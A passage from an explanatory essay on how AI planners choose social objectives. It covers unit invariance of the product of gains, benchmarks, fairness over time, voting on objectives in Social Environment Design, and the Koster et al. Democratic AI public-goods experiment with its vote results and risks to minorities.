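| Total | 30 | 23 | 29 | Do nothing | Open a wall |
| Lowest return | 6 | 3 | 7 | Move apples | Do nothing |
| Equality times productivity | 18 | 14 | 21 | Move apples | Do nothing |
| Nash welfare | 648 | 288 | 735 | Move apples | Move apples |

Only the product makes the same choice as before, because tripling one agent's returns triples the product for every option.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, apply this to the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but the price of anarchy based on the sum of payoffs rises from 1.5 to 1.625, while the one based on the product stays at 2.25. A planner that designed road tolls to minimise the sum-based figure could therefore choose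 different tolls just because it had measured one group of drivers' payoffs in different units. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) likewise treats insensitivity to units as crucial when combining agents with different reward functions, and notes that some existing fairness methods lack it.

A planner might instead put all agents on the same scale by dividing each agent's returns by the difference between its highest and lowest returns across the options. In the original orchard, these adjusted returns sum to 5.2 for doing nothing, 6.2 for the wall and 5.7 for moving the apples, so the planner would choose the wall. Now add a fourth option that would leave the first two agents with nothing and the third with 6. It scores worst, but it widens the range of the first two agents' returns. This changes the scores of the original options to 2.45, 2.20 and 2.46, so the planner would move the apples instead.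 Hall and colleagues reject this kind of adjustment because it violates the second axiom. It would be a particular problem in Harvest, where the planner draws a random list of walls each time, because the ranking of two walls would depend on which others were on the list.

However, the product does not fully satisfy the second axiom either. If the planner cannot compare agents at all, only dictatorships, which follow only one agent's preferences, satisfy all three axioms. The planner can use the product only if the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome. It then multiplies the agents' gains over that benchmark.

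The choice of benchmark can change the result. With a benchmark of zero apples for everyone, moving the apples scores highest. Suppose the third agent could instead gather 4 apples in another orchard, so its benchmark is 4. The wall would leave it with less than that, so the planner rules out the wall. Doing nothing then scores 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 and moving the apples scores 7 × 7 × 1 = 49, so the planner does nothing. An agent with a good alternative gets more protection than one without, which may seem fair between business partners but much less fair between a landlord and a homeless family.

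Ignoring the scale also discards information that may matter. If the third agent is a person who needs apples three times as badly as the others, tripling its returns reflects a real difference, which the total rightly includes. Under the product, this need has no more effect than a change of units. The product is reasonable when the planner cannot compare people's gains, but often the planner can compare them at least roughly.

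### Fair each day or fair over time

The planner must also choose the period over which to apply its objective. Hall and colleagues consider two agents who face two tasks, one after the other. An agent who does a task alone bears a burden of 10, and if they share it, each bears 8. The planner wants to minimise the burden on whoever is worse off. Sharing is better for each task considered separately, but taking turns is better over both tasks, because each agent then bears 10 in total instead of 16. Tossing a coin for each task also gives each agent an expected total burden of 10, but half the time one agent does both tasks and bears 20.

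They found a similar difference when simulating spare buses serving a city and a suburb for a week. A planner that tried to equalise the benefit every day left both areas with less benefit over the whole week than planners that could make up for a bad day later. The right period over which to equalise benefits depends on what the planner is distributing, because waiting for compensation is easier to accept for a slow bus than for a missed meal.

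### Voting on the objective

Instead of deriving an objective from axioms, a planner can ask the agents to choose it. In Social Environment Design, the framework that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, each round works as follows:

1. The participants report what they value.
2. A voting rule turns the reports into an objective, such as the total, the product or the lowest return.
3. The planner changes the environment or the rules to maximise that objective.
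4. The participants act in the new environment, each for its own benefit.
5. The next round starts from the state in which the last one ended, with a new vote.

The planner's own preferences may count in step 2. Counting them can add a moral limit that the voters would not have chosen, but it also allows for a planner that only wants revenue.

In the apple game that illustrates the framework, the vote sets η, the weight on the total return rather than the lowest return. Each agent has a fixed degree of selfishness between 0 and 1, and η is the average of these values. The planner then taxes apples in three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Zhang and colleagues present this as a research agenda and report no experimental results, so their work does not show whether such votes would lead to better outcomes.

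The main attraction of voting on the objective is that people who disagree about a particular wall may still agree on what walls should achieve. They also don't need to understand traffic or apple growth to choose between output and equality. But they have to foresee the consequences of their vote. Someone who votes to maximise the total because it sounds efficient may not realise that the planner will take five of their six apples.

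Agents who do foresee this have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the three agents favour an η of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the planner moves the apples and the first agent gets 7. If the first agent reports 1 instead, the average rises to 0.7, the planner opens the wall and that agent gets 12. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may report untruthfully, but leave the problem to future work. Using the median would prevent this example, because the middle report stays at 0.6 however far the first agent exaggerates, but the first two agents could still raise the median by exaggerating together.

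### Training a planner to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on results they had experienced and built a planner to maximise votes. Some of these researchers later built the planner that divides a field of flowers.

Four players each receive coins in every round and choose how many to put into a shared fund. One of them, the head player, always receives 10 coins. The other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner divides it among the players.

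The researchers compared the planner with three fixed rules. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund then holds 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins, which the rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
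| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the first, players can keep their coins and still benefit from what others contribute, and contributions fell over time. The second preserves the players' initial inequality. Under the third, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player, who in this example puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, had little reason to contribute more.

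Koster and colleagues trained the planner in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. They modelled how people vote. The best predictor was how much a player got back relative to the coins they had received.
3. They trained the planner to win as many of these simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other fixed rules in simulation.
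4. They tested the planner on new people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to use in a paid bonus game. Each of the four votes added 25 percentage points to the chance that the option it supported would be used, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

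| Rival | Share of votes for the planner |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian rule | 61% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Planner trained on perfectly self-interested simulated players | 57% of 736 |
| People trained to divide the fund | 62% of 244 |

The people in the last row had practised for about an hour, and they had a good reason to try hard because they earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of their coins.

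The planner's policy was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, except that players got back almost nothing unless they contributed about half of their coins. Its lead over that rule came mostly from groups with equal or fairly equal starting amounts. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

These results are good evidence that a planner can find a popular rule without anyone first deciding how to weigh equality against output. The method still weighs people against one another, though less visibly. In the voting model, a coin paid to a player who receives 2 per round counts five times as much as a coin paid to a player who receives 10. The final vote counts everyone equally regardless of how strongly they feel, so three people who slightly prefer a rule outvote one whom it ruins.

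The planner also learned to beat one particular rival, and a different rival might have produced a different policy. Tacchetti and colleagues' follow-up method, HCMD-zero, avoids this dependence on a chosen rival. It starts from random rules, has people vote between two versions of its own planner, and retrains on the results. After about seven cycles, its planner was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

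### Majorities and missing voters

In the orchard, the agents would choose to open the wall if they decided by simple majority. The first two get more apples with the wall open than under either alternative, so they would outvote the third, who is left with one apple. Voting on objectives instead would not change the result if the agents could work out which objective would lead the planner to open the wall.

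The head player in Koster and colleagues' game was also outnumbered, three to one, but could stop contributing. When the planner trained on self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, the head player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out as well. The vote-maximising planner therefore had to keep the head player contributing to please the other three. The third agent in the orchard can't protect itself this way, and neither can a small neighbourhood that a town wants to turn into a bypass. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk to minorities and suggest adding protections to the planner's objective, as laws protect minorities from real majorities.

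Repeated elections do not reliably solve the problem. In one version of the tax simulation by Karten and colleagues, the workers elected a new planner every tax year, after each candidate published its reasoning and tax rates. Some elections replaced a bad planner with a better one. In others, the majority exploited the minority, and welfare rose and fell as planners changed.

The lottery in Koster and colleagues' experiment made honest voting the best choice in the bonus game, but it does not prevent people from manipulating the planner's training. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may act differently to influence it. An objective derived from axioms can also be manipulated if it relies on agents' reports of their own gains. Hall and colleagues recommend using quantities that the planner can measure, such as how much electricity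 a household exports. Households cannot misreport these quantities, but the measurements may not match what they care about.

Someone also has to decide who votes. Koster and colleagues recruited online workers in the UK and the US. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest taking more care in choosing the people a decision affects, or drawing representatives by lot, and note that votes alone leave out the discussion through which people change their minds. Axioms don't determine who should be included either, because they apply only to agents the planner already counts. In the production-cap example, the two companies would vote unanimously for the cap, but their customers, who lose more than the companies gain, would have no vote.
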